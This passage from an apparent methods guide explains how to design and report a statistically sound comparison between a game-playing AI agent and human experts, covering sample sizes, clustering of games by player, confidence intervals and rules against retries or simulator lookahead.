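Although the claim is about current skill, readers should be able to see how much each side practised. Suppose the agent trained on 20,000 hours of game time. At the simulator's full speed, one copy would take 1,000 hours of wall-clock time. If the game paused for 0.4 seconds at every decision, as in the test, one copy would take 21,000 hours, and 100 copies in parallel would take almost nine days. The researchers should report the game time, the number of copies and the wall-clock time, along with the hours recorded on the experts' game accounts.

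The developers must stop changing the agent before anyone generates the test maps. Pan and colleagues used a similar safeguard in RealtimeBench when GPT-6.1-sol coached the faster Jev. They kept new instructions only if these raised Jev's score on tasks that weren't used to write them, and they ran the final test on a separate set of tasks. The second round of instructions failed this check on two of the six games, so they kept the earlier version for those games.

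Changing a game's maps leaves the rest of the game familiar, and changing its graphics may too. For *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 12 games from scratch and showed screenshots of them to an AI model. The model recognised none of the games but could still describe how half of them worked. In three older benchmarks, it recognised 67% to 100% of the games. Some familiarity is fine when comparing an AI with experts, since they know the game well too. A claim about learning an unfamiliar game would need much stronger precautions.

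### How many experts, and how many games each

The experts' average score is uncertain for two reasons. Some experts are better than others, and each expert has good and bad games. Baker and colleagues give a formula that combines the two. For N experts who play g games each, it leads to

standard error = √((σb² + σw²/g) / N)

where σb is the standard deviation of the experts' true averages and σw is the standard deviation of one expert's scores from game to game. The standard error is the typical distance between the average in the study and the average the researchers would find if they could test every expert without limit.

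Suppose the pilot suggests that σb is 10 points and σw is 20. Here are four ways to collect 144 games:

| Experts | Games each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 10.1 points |
| 6 | 24 | 4.4 points |
| 24 | 6 | 2.6 points |
| 144 | 1 | 1.9 points |

More games by one expert give a better estimate of that expert's average, but they don't show how other experts compare. Even after a million games, the standard error would be 10 points. The researchers probably wouldn't notice, because they couldn't see differences between people in one person's scores. If they treated the 144 games as independent, they would calculate a standard error of 20/√144, or 1.7 points, about a sixth of the correct figure.

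To have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs

N = 7.85 × (σb² + σw²/g) / 8²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. With six games each, or two hours of play, this gives 7.85 × 166.7/64 = 20.4, so 21 experts. Recruiting 24 leaves some room for dropouts and for the uncertainty in the agent's own score.

The study would need 62 experts if each played only one game, so the extra games help a lot at first. Baker and colleagues found the same pattern in all eight psychology and neuroscience data sets they examined, where results varied more within people than between them. But doubling the session from six games to 12 would reduce the number of experts only from 21 to 17, and no number of games would bring it below 13.

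Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. They use the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. In the strategy-game study, each expert is a group of games, and ρ is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2. *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies* gives the factor by which such grouping increases the required sample:

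variance inflation factor = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of observations in each group. With six games per expert, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so six games by one expert are worth only three games by different experts.

Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, describe a planned trial that shows how strict this limit can be. The trial aimed to raise a breastfeeding rate from 40% to 50%. Only 40 teams of midwives were available, 20 for each arm. With independent observations, each arm would need 385 women, and multiplying 385 by ρ gives the minimum number of teams per arm. If ρ were 0.005, two teams would be enough in principle. If it were 0.07, each arm would need 27 teams, and a trial with only 20 could not make up the difference by adding more women to each team.

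Game studies often run into this limit. *RuleSmith* (2026), a paper on automatic game balancing, reports that people won 48 of 60 games (80%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 88%) against the larger of two AI models. All the players were co-authors of the paper, and the totals imply only three players with 20 games each. The paper states that the interval treats the games as independent. If ρ were 0.2, as in the strategy-game example, the 60 games would be equivalent to about 12.5 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 52% to 94%.

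The agent can play many more games than any expert, and each game counts in full because the claim is about this one agent. To claim that their training method reliably produces expert-level agents, the researchers would have to train several agents and treat each as one player.

### The score and its interval

The study can use 24 test maps. Each expert plays six of them, so that six experts play each map. The agent plays every map 20 times on each clock. The main result is the agent's average score in live games minus the experts' average.

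With 480 live games, the agent's average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, assuming its scores vary as much as an expert's. Combining this with the experts' standard error of 2.6 gives 2.8 for the difference between the two averages, so the 95% interval extends about 5.8 points either side of that difference. The developer may claim "expert level" if the whole interval is above −8.

If an agent had a live score of 61 and the experts scored 68, the agent would be seven points behind, with an interval from −12.8 to −1.2. The developer could not make the claim, even though the measured gap is less than eight points. If the agent scored 67, the interval would run from −6.8 to 4.8, and the claim would hold. An agent exactly as good as the average expert would pass this test about 80% of the time.

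The researchers should write down this rule before the first scored game. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, also includes an analysis plan made in advance. The researchers should also publish each of the 24 experts' averages, since an agent can match the overall average while losing to half of the experts.

### Outside help and retries

A second copy of the simulator, running at 20 times normal speed, could play eight seconds ahead in the 0.4 seconds before each action and show the agent what would happen. That advantage would have nothing to do with the agent's reactions. Pan and colleagues don't let agents search the simulator or look at future states during scored play. The same rule makes sense here, although the agent may use any model of the game it learned in training.

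Another way to make the conditions equal would be to give the experts a simulator too. Canaan and colleagues take this idea to an absurd extreme, where the human player has so much help that the same program chooses the moves for both sides. A simpler option would be to follow the game's tournament rules, which typically ban notes, other software and advice during play. Under these rules, the agent's developers can't intervene during a game either.

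Every scheduled game should count, with no saving and reloading. If a computer crashes, someone who hasn't seen the score should decide whether to replay the game, using the same rule for people and the agent. These rules matter because the agent can easily try again. With a game-to-game standard deviation of 20 points, the best of five attempts will be about 23 points above the agent's average, nearly three times the margin in the claim.

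### What to report

A one-page table can hold the main choices. The right-hand column is filled in for the strategy-game study.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | live score within eight points of the average top-10% ranked player |
| Human players | 24, invited at random from the ladder; number who declined |
| Practice and pay | two unscored games; $40 an hour plus a bonus for average score |
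| Interface | same screen, mouse and keyboard; click errors added for the agent |
| Human clock | live at normal speed |
| Agent's clocks | live (main result), paused, equal wall-clock time |
| Latency | 0.4 s on average; median, 90th percentile and hardware |
| Training | 20,000 hours of game time on 100 copies; experts' recorded hours |
| Test games | 24 new maps; six games per expert, 480 per clock for the agent |
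| Result | difference in average score with a 95% interval; every expert's average |
| Help and retries | no simulator search, notes or advice; replays only after technical faults |
| Remaining differences | the agent doesn't tire and judges distances more accurately |
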